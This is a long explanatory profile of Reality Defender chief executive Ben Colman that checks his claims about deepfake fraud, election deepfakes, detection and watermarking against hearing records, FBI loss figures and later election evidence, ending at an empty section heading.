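# Ben Colman on deepfakes, their detection and the regulation of AI impersonation

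## Who is Ben Colman, and why does he treat AI impersonation as a fraud problem?

A deepfake is audio, video or an image that someone has made or altered with AI to pass for a real person or event. Ben Colman is the co-founder and chief executive of Reality Defender, a New York company that sells deepfake detection software. He comments often on impersonation fraud, elections and the duties of online platforms, and on 16 April 2024 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee about election deepfakes. He defined deepfakes there as media that somebody has altered with AI, for fraud or disinformation, so as to pose as a real American or invent a person who doesn't exist, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025), the printed record of the hearing. His definition focuses on false identity and leaves out much of what people ordinarily call deepfakes, such as a film studio's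 younger version of an ageing actor. Colman has since mostly treated deepfakes as a security problem, the way a bank treats a stolen password.

Fraud over the telephone depends on voice cloning, the generation of speech in a particular person's voice from a recorded sample. A speech model is first trained on recordings of many people, from which it learns how text turns into sound and how speakers differ in pitch, timbre and accent. Because of that training, a short clip is enough to copy a new speaker. The software condenses the clip into a list of numbers describing the voice, and the model uses them to read out whatever the user types in that voice. Zohaib Ahmed, whose company Resemble AI sells both synthetic voices and a detector for them, told the same hearing that minutes or even seconds of audio are enough. Colman put the requirement at 20 to 30 seconds in *Why detecting dangerous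 AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025), an article for the World Economic Forum. A voicemail greeting or a conference talk would provide enough audio.

### From Goldman Sachs to Reality Defender

Colman came to deepfakes through bank security. While finishing graduate school at New York University, he co-created PlaceAVote, which he calls the first voting platform built on a blockchain (a ledger shared across many computers so that nobody can secretly alter it). He had also worked on consumer privacy as an intern at Google. From 2015 to 2017 he was in the office of the chief information officer at Goldman Sachs, where he worked on commercialising the bank's technology and investing in outside companies, specialising in cybersecurity. These details come from Goldman Sachs' *Q&A with Ben Colman, Co-Founder and CEO of Reality Defender*, an interview for the bank's former employees.

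His two years and an internship fall far short of the "10 years at Goldman Sachs and Google" that Senator Richard Blumenthal credited him with when introducing him in 2024. Reality Defender's biography of him, which is vaguer but compatible with the Goldman dates, says he led cybersecurity commercialisation at the bank and "worked with the partnerships team at Google". His knowledge of bank fraud therefore comes from working briefly at one bank and spending longer selling to several.

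Colman traces the company's origins to his time at Goldman, when the bank was launching consumer banking products and considering voice authentication, software that recognises customers by how they speak. He recalls that the bank tested several vendors' products and found that some occasionally mistook a computer-generated voice for a real one. Today's kind of AI voice cloning did not yet exist, so the testers used software that film and game companies used to make virtual characters. Colman names no vendor and gives no failure rate, and nobody else seems to have published an account of the tests. After the tests, he wondered what would happen to such systems once fraudsters could get better tools.

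He has also told the story in other ways. He told the senators that he and his colleagues had seen disinformation affect their loved ones. In *Reality Defender vs the deepfake era*, a customer profile by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, he said the company began as a non-profit research project ahead of the 2020 US election. The three accounts can all be true, though each suits its audience.

The election project had a parent organisation, the AI Foundation. *Reality Defender and AI Foundation have/had a hierarchical relationship*, an entry in LittleSis' database of ties between organisations, lists an earlier Reality Defender under the foundation from 2017. That program ran while its user browsed the web and, much like antivirus software, scanned each image and video for known fakes and signs of alteration. The recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle also traces the present company to the AI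 Foundation and dates its launch as a business to 2021. Reality Defender's *Company and Culture* describes the company's ancestor as a nonprofit research initiative, which Reality Defender elsewhere dates to 2018. The AI Foundation still had some tie to the start-up in October 2024, when it posted the company's funding news on its website.

Colman told AWS that "there were no deepfakes in the 2020 election" for the election tool to detect, and he reckoned the project was three or four years ahead of its market. Demand came instead from banks and other large organisations worried about who was on the phone. So his emphasis on fraud has commercial as well as intellectual origins.

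### How a cloned voice gets past a bank's phone check

A bank that uses voice authentication first enrols the customer by recording them talking for a while. Software reduces the recording to a voiceprint, a set of numbers much like the one a cloning tool extracts. On every later call, the software makes a new voiceprint and accepts the caller if its similarity to the stored one passes a threshold. The threshold has to allow for some variation, since people catch colds and call from noisy streets.

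The fraudster needs a clip of the customer's speech and a few personal details, perhaps stolen in a data breach. He calls the bank and uses a cloning tool to speak in the customer's voice. Because the tool reproduces the features that the voiceprint measures, the match can clear the threshold. He answers the security questions with the stolen details, then asks for something he can profit from, such as a new destination for payments or a password reset. A voiceprint match shows only whether the caller sounds like the customer. It doesn't show whether a living person is speaking, which is where the products at Goldman fell short.

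Call screening is meant to answer that separate question. Many large organisations greet callers with an automated menu, known as interactive voice response (IVR), and the screening software analyses the caller's voice at that stage for traces that speech generators leave behind. Regan writes in *The Agentic AI Caller Problem Nobody's Talking About*, a post for Reality Defender, that this takes under half a second and happens before the menu system assigns the call to a queue. The bank then applies its own rules, and can send the call to an automated line, warn the employee who picks up, or end the call. For payments and account changes, Reality Defender's *Financial Services* recommends that an alert prompt a pause and a "trusted callback" before anyone approves the request.

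The callback is the most reliable part of this arrangement, because a thief with a perfect voice clone still cannot answer the real customer's phone. Yet Reality Defender's *How a Global Bank Defends Contact Centers Against Deepfake Threats*, a case study of an unnamed client, reports that fake calls had got past both voice biometrics and callback checks. It does not explain how they got past the callbacks. Perhaps the thieves had taken over the customers' numbers, or staff called back a number that the caller had supplied. Either would be a fault in the procedure that a voice detector cannot fix.

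The same case study contains the company's most concrete figures for what screening finds. The software analysed more than 1.7 million customer calls in 2024 and identified about 960 synthetic voices, or roughly one call in 1,800. The company's *Financial Services* page describes what looks like the same deployment, but gives the year as 2025 and adds a caveat missing from the case study, that the findings are "synthetic speech, not confirmed fraud". The company does not report how many of the 960 alerts were mistakes. At that volume, a detector that wrongly flagged only 0.06% of genuine callers would raise about a thousand false alerts.

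### Customers and investors

Reality Defender sells organisations software that estimates the probability that a voice, face or image is synthetic. The software feeds that score into systems the client already runs, such as call-centre platforms, Zoom and Microsoft Teams. AWS's profile of the company lists Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, JP Morgan and government agencies in the United States and Britain among its customers, and puts its staff at 55. Software developers can run 50 free scans a month, according to *Reality Defender*, a profile by Y Combinator, the start-up investor that accepted the company into its Winter 2022 intake.

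Some of the company's customers are also investors in it. In October 2024 the company announced that it had expanded its first large funding round to $33 million. Illuminate Financial led the round, joined by Accenture, the venture arms of Booz Allen and IBM, and the Jefferies Family Office (Reality Defender, 2024). Earlier backers DCVC, Y Combinator and the Partnership Fund for New York City invested again. The bank BNY, Samsung Next and Fusion Fund followed in 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Reality Defender secures new investments, wins innovation challenge*.

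In September 2026 the audit and advisory firm KPMG LLP took a minority stake in Reality Defender, again for an undisclosed sum. *KPMG LLP acquires stake in deepfake detection business Reality Defender* (Umesh, 2026) reports that KPMG plans to add the detection software to its cyber and fraud-prevention practices, and *KPMG investment in Reality Defender backs hiring spree to fight deepfakes* (Burt, 2026) links the deal to hiring. KPMG will therefore advise clients on impersonation fraud while owning part of a company that sells a remedy for it. Commenting on the deal, Colman repeated the argument he has made since his time at Goldman, that people used to treat a familiar voice or face as proof of identity and no longer can.

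### The claims he makes about fraud

At the 2024 hearing, Colman said banks were scanning "every single phone call" they received, while nobody protected "my parents, my grandparents". He compared this with email, where the provider blocks viruses and the user needs no expertise.

The first half is hard to confirm. He named no bank at the hearing, and only the banks could independently verify it. He later told AWS that his company scans all voice traffic in and out of clients' call centres, but the case study describes a narrower job that began with recordings of sensitive calls, such as those where customers prove who they are. The second half is better supported. Ahmed told the senators that Resemble offered a free detector to anyone who uploaded a file, but that is of no use to a grandparent in the middle of a frightening call. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from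 Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025) records Senator John Hickenlooper opening a later hearing with a description of such calls, in which scammers clone a relative's voice and have it beg for ransom. Colman's own company does little to help these consumers, since he told the 2024 hearing that it does not sell directly to them. He looks to regulation to protect them, which would also widen his market.

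By July 2025, fraud had become central to Colman's argument about deepfakes. He wrote in his World Economic Forum article that deepfakes had long made headlines as tools for electoral manipulation and celebrity scandal, but "that era is over". His main example was the theft from the engineering firm Arup in January 2024. A finance worker in Hong Kong joined a video call on which everyone else was a deepfake, impersonating the firm's UK-based chief financial officer and several colleagues. They asked for urgent approval for a confidential acquisition, and the worker authorised 15 transfers totalling $25.5 million. The fraud went undiscovered for weeks.

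The Arup case shows that a single call can cost a company a fortune, but it is weaker evidence for detection software. Colman himself cites a fraud that was stopped without it. When fraudsters cloned the voice of Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, including his accent, an executive stopped them by asking a question that only Vigna could answer. Colman also recommends precautions of this kind, including agreed safe words, callbacks to numbers verified in advance and compulsory delays on large transfers. Any of these might have saved Arup's money without a model that can tell real faces from fake ones.

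The company's newest warning concerns automated AI callers. Levin, in *The AI Voice Agent Problem*, explains on the company's site that a language model generates the words and a speech model speaks them, in a cloned voice if the operator chooses, fast enough to hold a conversation. At the Senate hearing, Colman had forecast live, one-to-one fake calls to voters; his colleagues now describe the same technique being used against call centres. Unlike a robocall, which plays a recording and hangs up, an AI caller can pick the right menu option, answer the security questions and adapt when the employee goes off script. Regan argues that ordinary fraud controls miss such callers because they look for odd behaviour, such as a burst of calls from one number or repeated failed log-ins, which a well-made AI caller doesn't show. The trade press took up the warning in July 2026, when *The agentic caller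 always rings at scale* (McConvey, 2026) covered the risk to call centres' capacity and to their fraud statistics. Colman has also told AWS that his company detected the first voice-based denial-of-service attack, a flood of calls meant to jam the lines, on an unnamed client among the ten largest US companies.

Four months later the company had softened its tone a good deal. Male (2026), in *Agentic AI bots aren't the enemy*, reports that AI callers make up 3–5% of incoming calls across Reality Defender's deployments. Most are legitimate, such as a customer's assistant rebooking a flight or a medical provider's bot checking a patient's insurance, but a few are hostile. Male advises companies to route these calls to an automated line rather than hang up on them, and concedes that this is an awkward thing for a detection company to admit. It is also awkward for Colman's argument. In 2024, at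 least as the company sold it, a synthetic voice on a bank's line was rare and nearly always suspicious. If one caller in twenty or thirty is now a machine, usually with a legitimate purpose, then correctly detecting a synthetic voice gives the bank much weaker evidence of a crime.

### What the loss figures support

The best official count of AI-related scams in 2025 comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims. Its report for that year was the first to give losses for these scams, listing 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The center received 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime of all kinds, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. AI-related scams therefore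 made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

Even the $893 million covers much more than what Colman talks about. The category includes fake social media profiles and forged identity documents as well as cloned voices and fake videos. Investment scams account for $632 million of it, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That leaves roughly $260 million for everything else, including scams that impersonate chief executives or grandchildren. One theft on the scale of Arup's would be about a tenth of that remainder, so a few large cases can change the total considerably from year to year.

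The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, and it is probably right. They count only crimes that victims report and realise involved AI, and victims are less likely to realise this when the clone is good. Even if the true AI-linked losses were three times the recorded ones, they would be about an eighth of all the internet crime losses that Americans reported.

Much larger numbers circulate, and the one most often cited for 2026 comes from a vendor. Ahmed (2026), in *The growing problem of knowing what's real*, uses Resemble AI's own database to count more than 1,500 verified deepfake incidents this year and $1.5 billion in direct losses. The article also promotes Resemble's detection plug-in. Those figures average about $1 million per incident, compared with about $40,000 per AI-related complaint to the FBI. The most likely reason for the gap is that a database of known incidents collects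 spectacular cases from around the world, while the FBI collects ordinary ones. Ahmed also cites an "estimated reach" of 407.5 billion, fifty times the world's population, which must be a count of views. No official 2026 figure is available yet to compare with his total; the FBI published its 2025 numbers in April 2026.

Colman's own statistics are no better supported. In the World Economic Forum article he wrote that deepfake fraud in North America rose 1,740% between 2022 and 2023 and that losses passed $200 million in the first quarter of 2025. He named no source for either figure. Without a starting figure, the percentage does not show how much fraud there was. The $200 million is plausible, since a year at that pace would total $800 million, close to the FBI's figure for all AI-related complaints, but a reader cannot tell which losses it includes. He also quoted the consultancy Deloitte's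 projection of $40 billion in AI-enabled fraud by 2027. That is nearly double what Americans reported losing to all internet crime in 2025, so either unreported losses are very large or the forecast is much too high.

He has better support for how often companies face these attacks. Ahmed cites a September 2026 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 41% of 297 senior cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a deepfake attack on an employee's audio call in the previous twelve months, and 36% said the same of video calls. These figures cover only attacks that somebody noticed and don't show how many succeeded, but they make it hard to dismiss the Arup case as a freak event.

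I would put more weight on where the FBI's money went.

About 70% of the AI-linked losses came from investment scams, in which scammers persuade victims to send the money themselves. Screening a bank's incoming calls does not protect these victims, because the deception takes place in messages, advertisements and videos that the bank never receives. The figures support Colman's complaint that ordinary people lack protection far more than they support his choice of the corporate video call as the typical case.

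## What did he warn the Senate about elections, and what has happened since?

Colman's most prominent public appearance was about elections rather than fraud. On 16 April 2024 he testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired. The other three witnesses were Zohaib Ahmed of Resemble AI, Rijul Gupta, whose company Deep Media sells deepfake detection, and David Scanlan, who runs New Hampshire's elections as its secretary of state. Three of the four witnesses had a detector to promote, and none of them studies how false information affects voters.

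Colman began by playing three recordings of Blumenthal's voice and asking the room which were real. In each clip, according to Iyer's (2024) transcript in *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI & Election Deepfakes*, the senator introduces himself and says he is a diehard baseball fan, first of the Red Sox, then the Royals, then the Yankees. All three were fake. Blumenthal replied that anybody ought to know he was no Royals fan, and apologized to Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican. He was joking, but he had caught a fake by its content rather than its sound, much as the Ferrari executive did. The demonstration was a weak test of human hearing because it had no genuine clip to compare with the fakes. Ahmed's version was fairer because it included one real recording among four.

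Colman's main argument was that corrections come too late. In the written statement he submitted for Reality Defender, he said that a fake reaches millions of people in minutes, while exposing it takes hours or days and the exposure reaches a much smaller audience. When he spoke to the senators, he repeated the point about speed but left out the one about audience size. He also left out his written concession that deepfakes in two recent foreign elections "may not have changed the overall outcome", and said only that the fakes had spread to millions.

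Colman again put one of his two forecasts in his written testimony and gave the other aloud. In a sentence he did not read to the senators, he wrote that deepfakes would have "a sizable impact" on that November's election, and on every later one, unless lawmakers quickly required their detection wherever Americans consume content. He never defined "a sizable impact", so it is unclear whether he meant changed votes, people kept from voting or lost trust.

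Colman made his spoken forecast when Senator Amy Klobuchar asked why labels and watermarks would not be enough. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he described the fake Biden call in New Hampshire as a single prerecorded message sent to many people, and not a very good one. He expected live, personal calls to replace it. A voter might hear the faked voice of a husband, wife or boss insisting that they get to the office early on election day, and an election official might be told that their precinct had moved three hours away.

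### The fake Biden call

On the weekend before New Hampshire's presidential primary on 23 January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice told Democrats to save their votes for November and said that voting that Tuesday would only help Republicans re-elect Donald Trump. Blumenthal told the hearing that a street magician had made the recording with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Her acquaintances rang to ask what she meant, and she reported the call to the state's attorney general.

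The attorney general's office estimated that voters received between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. Scanlan told the senators that the calls did not seem to have affected the election. He said that turnout broke the record in the Republican primary, and that Democratic turnout was the highest for a year when a sitting president was running.

Turnout is poor evidence of whether the calls kept people at home, because nobody could have noticed if 500 votes were missing from a total of several hundred thousand. When Blumenthal pressed him on this, Scanlan agreed that the true effect was unknown. But the calls can't have deterred very many people, since they reached at most 25,000, many of whom recognised the trick or had no plans to vote.

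The response to the call counts against Colman's argument about corrections. State and national reporters were already in New Hampshire with little to write about, and Scanlan's office, the attorney general and the governor used them to tell voters that the call was false. Their correction almost certainly reached far more people than the call did. Blumenthal had addressed this point in his opening statement, saying that a deepfake of a president attracts national attention, whereas one of a city council candidate may appear where the local newspaper has closed and nobody is left to check it. Colman's argument is therefore a good one about small races, though he presented it as applying everywhere.

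Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, admitted arranging the calls and said he had wanted to warn the country about AI. In September 2024 the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls, had already agreed to pay $1 million. But in June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, after his lawyers argued that the Democratic primary was not a real election because the national party had refused to recognise it.

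Scanlan said at the hearing that a human impressionist could have made the same call. The federal fine partly supports his point, because the rule against faking a caller's number would have applied to an impressionist too.

### Errors in the testimony

Several of Colman's examples were wrong or less exact than he made them sound. He told the senators in both his spoken and written testimony that Slovenia's recent election had shown how deepfakes could interfere with a vote, and the written version blamed Russia. Slovenia had held no national election since 2022. He almost certainly meant Slovakia, where a fake recording appeared two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023. In it, the liberal party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Slovak law restricts campaigning and coverage just before polling day, which made the recording hard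 to rebut in time, and Šimečka's party lost. This is the best real example of Colman's argument about timing, but nobody has shown that the recording decided the result or that Russia made it.

In the written statement, Colman also blamed high school students in Baltimore and in Putnam County, New York, for deepfakes of their principals. Students were responsible in Putnam County. The Baltimore deepfake was a recording in which a principal appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks, and police charged the school's athletic director in that case nine days after the hearing. Colman had stated a guess as a fact, though he couldn't have known about the later arrest.

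His most dramatic example was the fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon. He said that it had appeared "a few months ago" and caused a $100 billion flash crash before the market recovered. The image dates from 22 May 2023, almost eleven months before he testified. News reports at the time recorded a dip of about 0.3% in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. The index was worth roughly $35 trillion, so his $100 billion figure is about right. But "flash crash" is much too strong a term for a fall that lasted minutes and was no larger than investors see on most trading days. The local fire department denied the explosion the same morning, so this correction also came fairly quickly.

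Earlier in the hearing he had told Hawley that 98% of all deepfakes are pornographic and that 99% of the people they target are women. He credited a House Oversight committee, which was repeating figures from a 2023 count by Home Security Heroes, a website that reviews security products. The count covered deepfake videos posted online. It left out voice cloning over the telephone, which Colman's company screens for banks, so the figures can't be true of "all deepfakes" as he defined the word. They do support his broader point to Hawley that sexual humiliation was already a mass problem while election deepfakes were still mostly a prospect. This was by far the best-supported point he made that day, although the hearing was about elections.

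### The 2024 vote

Colman was more guarded by the autumn. With less than 45 days left before the election, he wrote in *U.S. Agencies Warn Against Deepfake Influence as Election Nears* that no major AI incident had yet greatly disrupted American democracy, though one might be only a matter of time. He was commenting on a warning from the Foreign Malign Influence Center, a US intelligence office, that Russia, China and Iran were using AI to speed up their propaganda. One of their methods was to get prominent Americans to repost fakes as genuine.

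Shortly before the 2024 vote, Colman shifted his warning to the period after it. In *Political Deepfakes Won't Stop on Election Day*, he worried that fabricated videos of ballot fraud could provoke unrest during a slow count and endanger election workers. He added that 2024 was only a rehearsal, whatever damage it brought. His forecast is hard to disprove if he applies it to the next election each time one passes quietly.

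Tuquero (2026) concludes in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, a PolitiFact fact-check, that AI played no outsized part in spreading misinformation during the 2024 election. People trying to deceive voters mostly used older methods, such as real pictures with false captions and staged scenes. According to VICE, Britain's Alan Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections. VICE itself, not the institute, extended that finding to the United States.

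Some political deepfakes that year weren't meant to fool anyone. NPR (2024) reported that Indonesia's Golkar party released a video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Three American presidential candidates offered voters chatbot versions of themselves, according to the Social Science Research Council.

Colman's forecast was conditional on Congress not acting. Congress passed no law of the kind he wanted, and the sizable impact still didn't come. In his defence, other people took precautions. PolitiFact reported that sixteen states had passed laws on AI in campaigns, and that the federal Election Assistance Commission had published advice for officials on communicating with voters amid fakes. Tuquero also cites a November 2025 study which found that campaigns had held back because they feared how the press and public would react, though that fear will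 restrain them only until somebody takes the risk.

### The 2026 midterms

In February 2026 Colman told the trade press that his company didn't "really speculate" about elections, but he predicted that there would "undoubtedly" be more deepfakes attacking candidates on social media. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* also quotes his view that community notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X, could not keep up. This forecast was more modest than the one he gave the Senate, because he did not estimate how many voters would change their minds.

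He was right about the volume. By early October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track political advertising, had found almost 170 AI-generated political ads, with $80 million spent on them (Franz and Ridout, 2026, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*). Later that month the count was 220 ads and more than $137 million. The spending figure for the 2024 cycle was $50,000, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The project thinks its total is almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to spot and many of the ads don't disclose it.

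These sums measure what sponsors spent on ads that used AI, and not every such ad is a deepfake in Colman's sense. For example, the Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt benefited from cartoonish videos that worked more like memes. Many of the ads came from campaigns, party committees and political groups. The anonymous strangers and foreign agents Colman had described to the Senate were not the main source.

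James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was among the most frequent targets. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee published a video of an AI-generated Talarico reading out posts the real Talarico had written. In June a conservative group, Citizens for Sanity, released six ads. One showed him in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about changing children's gender, though he had said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another showed him rolling out a welcome mat at the border but left out the "lock on the door" he had mentioned along with it. Most of the group's AI ads got about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, Tuquero found, and the singing one had millions of views online.

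His opponent, Ken Paxton, went further in September with a realistic ad, described in Walker's (2026) *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. Paxton's campaign stitched together Talarico's real remarks about God and biological sex, changed some of the wording, and had an artificial Talarico deliver the result. An ad like this is harder to answer than pure invention because the candidate has to explain which words he really said. Viewers can't learn that from a detector, even one that correctly flags the video as synthetic.

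Talarico won. The general verdict is the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republican strategists, whose party had lost heavily, said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had plenty left to try. A companion radio piece, *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026), adds that AI companies gathered data during the campaign that will help them aim future ads at very narrow audiences.

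One victory doesn't prove the ads were harmless, since Talarico might have won by more without them. The ads might also have helped him by annoying people. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker before the vote that Paxton would probably have done better to use the real quotations on their own, given how much voters of both parties distrust AI. Still, if deepfakes had the power that Colman described in 2024, a closely watched Senate race with repeated, well-funded deepfakes of one candidate was a likely place to see it.

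Colman's forecast of live impersonation calls came true for officials within five months of his warning. In September 2024 someone posing as Ukraine's former foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, held a live video call with Senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, and asked him politically loaded questions about the coming election. Cardin grew suspicious and ended the call. AI callers now ring company call centres, which shows that the technology can hold conversations with strangers at scale, but no comparable wave of calls to voters has come to light. Post-election accounts focus on advertisements, chatbots and the needs of election offices. A few calls to voters could have gone unnoticed, because a personal call leaves less of a trace than a television ad, but a campaign large enough to shift a statewide result would probably have drawn complaints, as the Biden call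 did within hours.

### Trust

People who think the alarm was justified now argue that deepfakes damage trust, and rarely that they changed a result. An interviewee told NPR after the 2024 elections that there had been "a general polluting of the information ecosystem", and that people had begun to give up on working out what was true. Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker that he worries less about people falling for fakes than about a politician caught on a genuine recording dismissing it as fake.

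Gupta had made the same argument at the 2024 hearing, and it has held up better than Colman's forecast because it doesn't depend on any single fake succeeding. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, adds that a viewer who knows a video is synthetic may still come to dislike the person in it.

A Utah Valley University study offers some experimental support for taking fakes seriously. It found that deepfakes moved opinion as effectively as real recordings and that viewers rated them at least as credible, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. It is worrying that viewers find fakes so credible, but the result is less worrying for elections. Real attack ads usually have little effect in a general election, so a fake one that works about as well would usually have little effect too.

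Trust is much harder to measure. In a Marist University poll from March 2026, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. But the poll measured what people feared eight months before they voted. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, describe survey data in which election officials' main concerns were the accuracy of AI-generated election content and its effect on public confidence. Officials are well placed to judge the risk, but their concerns don't show how much confidence anyone has lost. Americans' faith in their institutions was already falling for other reasons, as Persily acknowledges when he describes AI as making an existing trend worse.

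Scanlan gave the senators the best reason not to dismiss the danger when he said that just one serious incident, in which an election at least appeared to have broken down, would make confidence very hard to win back. Two quiet elections are good evidence against Colman's written prediction that the impact would be sizable in November 2024 and every time after that, though they are weak evidence against a rare event of the kind Scanlan described.

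Colman's own evidence on trust is an anecdote in *2026 Deepfake Outlook*. He wrote that even his parents and their friends now question everything they see, and he attributed this to the spread of deepfakes rather than to his warnings. His parents may be a special case, but most voters have heard far more warnings about political deepfakes than they have knowingly seen examples, and either the warnings or the deepfakes could lead them to doubt a genuine recording.

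## How does he think fakes should be detected, and how reliable is detection?

A listener who doubts a recording can either look for provenance, meaning evidence of where the file came from, or use software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. Colman calls the second method inference, and his company sells software that does it. He has argued against relying on provenance since 2023, though he is much less dismissive of it now.

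### Signed records and watermarks

The leading system of signed records is Content Credentials, an industry standard often called C2PA after the coalition behind it. A camera or editing program writes a record of how it made or changed a file. It then computes a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the file, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anybody can later recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. Leica, Sony and Nikon have worked on cameras that sign each photograph as they take it, which gives the picture what Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* calls a "birth certificate".

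A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the record is true, and heise online's *Photo news* describes a camera that signed records for pictures it had not taken. The record is also easy to lose, because it is separate from the picture itself and a screenshot doesn't copy it. Most genuine photographs have no Content Credentials, so a missing record is not a sign that a picture is fake.

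A watermark is a pattern of slight changes that the generator makes to the picture or sound itself. People don't notice the changes, but a matching detector can read them. Google's version is SynthID. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) used a 256-bit watermark from Meta and counted it as present if the detector recovered at least 75% of the bits. An unmarked image should match about half the bits by luck. Matching 75% would be like getting 192 heads in 256 coin tosses, so accidental false alarms should almost never happen. But a watermark detector can find only the marks it was built to read, and it can't identify images from generators that don't add one.

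### Inference

To build an inference detector, developers train a model on large numbers of real and fake files until its scores separate them. The model learns the traces that generators leave behind. For example, many image generators enlarge a small picture in stages, which leaves faint regular patterns in the fine detail. Colman told the senators that his company looked for such patterns, using what he called frequency domain analysis, when it identified the fake Pentagon photograph. Reality Defender's software gives each new file a score from 1 to 99 showing its confidence that the file is a deepfake, according to the company's *Deepfake Detection*.

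This works on unlabelled files and does not require the cooperation of the generator's maker. The score is still an estimate based on how closely a file resembles past examples, so fakes from a new generator that leaves different traces may go undetected. The score also cannot show who made a file or why.

Colman acknowledges several of these limits. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said the company assumes it will "never see the ground truth", meaning that nobody will ever confirm whether a given file was real. The software might therefore give a client a confidence level of 95% or 62%, which the client should treat as "just one signal among many". In *The limits of AI-based deepfake detection*, an interview with Help Net Security, he said the training data must represent the population's accents, dialects and skin tones, or the detector will make more mistakes about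 people who are underrepresented in the data. A bank using it could repeatedly challenge genuine customers because of how they speak. He gave no error rates for different groups.

### How his view of watermarks changed

In May 2023 a technology company announced a tool to give users background on images and mark AI-generated ones. In *The Inadequacy of Deepfake Watermarking*, Colman replied that people who make fakes to deceive will not label them, and that they often use open-source tools that add no watermark. He also thought it unfair to expect ordinary users to interpret the background information.

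He went further that autumn, after President Biden's executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to develop guidance on watermarking. Colman wrote in *Dangerous Limitations in the AI Executive Order* that "watermarking isn't effective." He said that people could remove watermarks or add them to genuine images, and that some companies already offered this for a fee. He also objected that the firms selling AI generators had developed and promoted the scheme, and said nobody should expect them to build effective oversight of their own products.

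The conflict of interest is real, but Colman has one too. In the same post, he described his detection models as "created without conflict of interest" and urged the government to spend its limited resources on the method he sells. He later told Help Net Security that detection firms should get access to new generators before release so that they can train on the output. This also depends on the generator companies' cooperation, and a company that refuses to watermark its images may well refuse to give early access too.

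By the 2024 hearing he had softened his view of provenance. He still said that it "presupposes" that everyone follows the same rules, and warned that a false watermark gives a false sense of security. But he called provenance and inference "two sides of the same coin" and suggested that the witnesses' companies could work together. In the Help Net Security interview he said that both can be highly effective and that they work better together. In its own explanation of the two methods, Reality Defender also recommends combining them, though it calls inference "more robust and adaptable". It wrongly says there that provenance requires the unaltered original for comparison. Checking a signature or a watermark requires only the file and the right key or detector.

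In *How to Win the War Against AI Slop*, published in January, Colman (2026) wrote that "technology alone is not a silver bullet", including his own. A month later he told Jess Weatherbed of The Verge, for *If Big Tech cared about fighting AI slop, we wouldn't be drowning in it*, that unlabelled fakes would not be spreading as they are if C2PA alone were enough. He said that relying entirely on labels assumes that malicious content comes from only a few tools, which is "the absolute wrong assumption". Weatherbed notes that Reality Defender is a member of the C2PA initiative.

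His emphasis has changed, but he hasn't reversed his position. Even in 2023 he objected to watermarks as the "primary" defence, and he now objects to them as the only one. Few people defend relying on watermarks alone. Andy Parsons, who runs Adobe's work on content authenticity, also told Weatherbed that C2PA was not a silver bullet.

Colman's argument about bad actors is strongest for the crimes his company deals with. A thief who clones a voice on his own computer will not sign the result, and an ordinary phone call can't carry Content Credentials. The argument is weaker for political ads and viral images, because many of the people who make them use mainstream tools and don't particularly want to hide it.

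### The Maryland study

Colman's 2023 post drew on a University of Maryland study that he did not name, almost certainly *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023). The study supports what he said about watermarks. The researchers removed several kinds of watermark from images and also got detectors to report watermarks in images that had none.

He left out the same paper's findings about detectors like his. Saberi and colleagues extended their mathematics to classifiers, models trained to separate real images from fake ones, and found a trade-off between reliability (accuracy on ordinary files) and robustness (accuracy on files that somebody has slightly altered). As fakes come to resemble real images more closely, detectors have to rely on small differences, which small alterations can hide. The researchers also demonstrated the trade-off on existing detectors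 and described watermarking, despite its faults, as "becoming a more sensible choice" than classifiers.

The result does not show that inference is useless, and the experiments tested images, not telephone voices. But Colman used the paper to argue that the government should prefer inference to watermarks, although the paper leaned towards watermarks.

### What an alert means when fakes are rare

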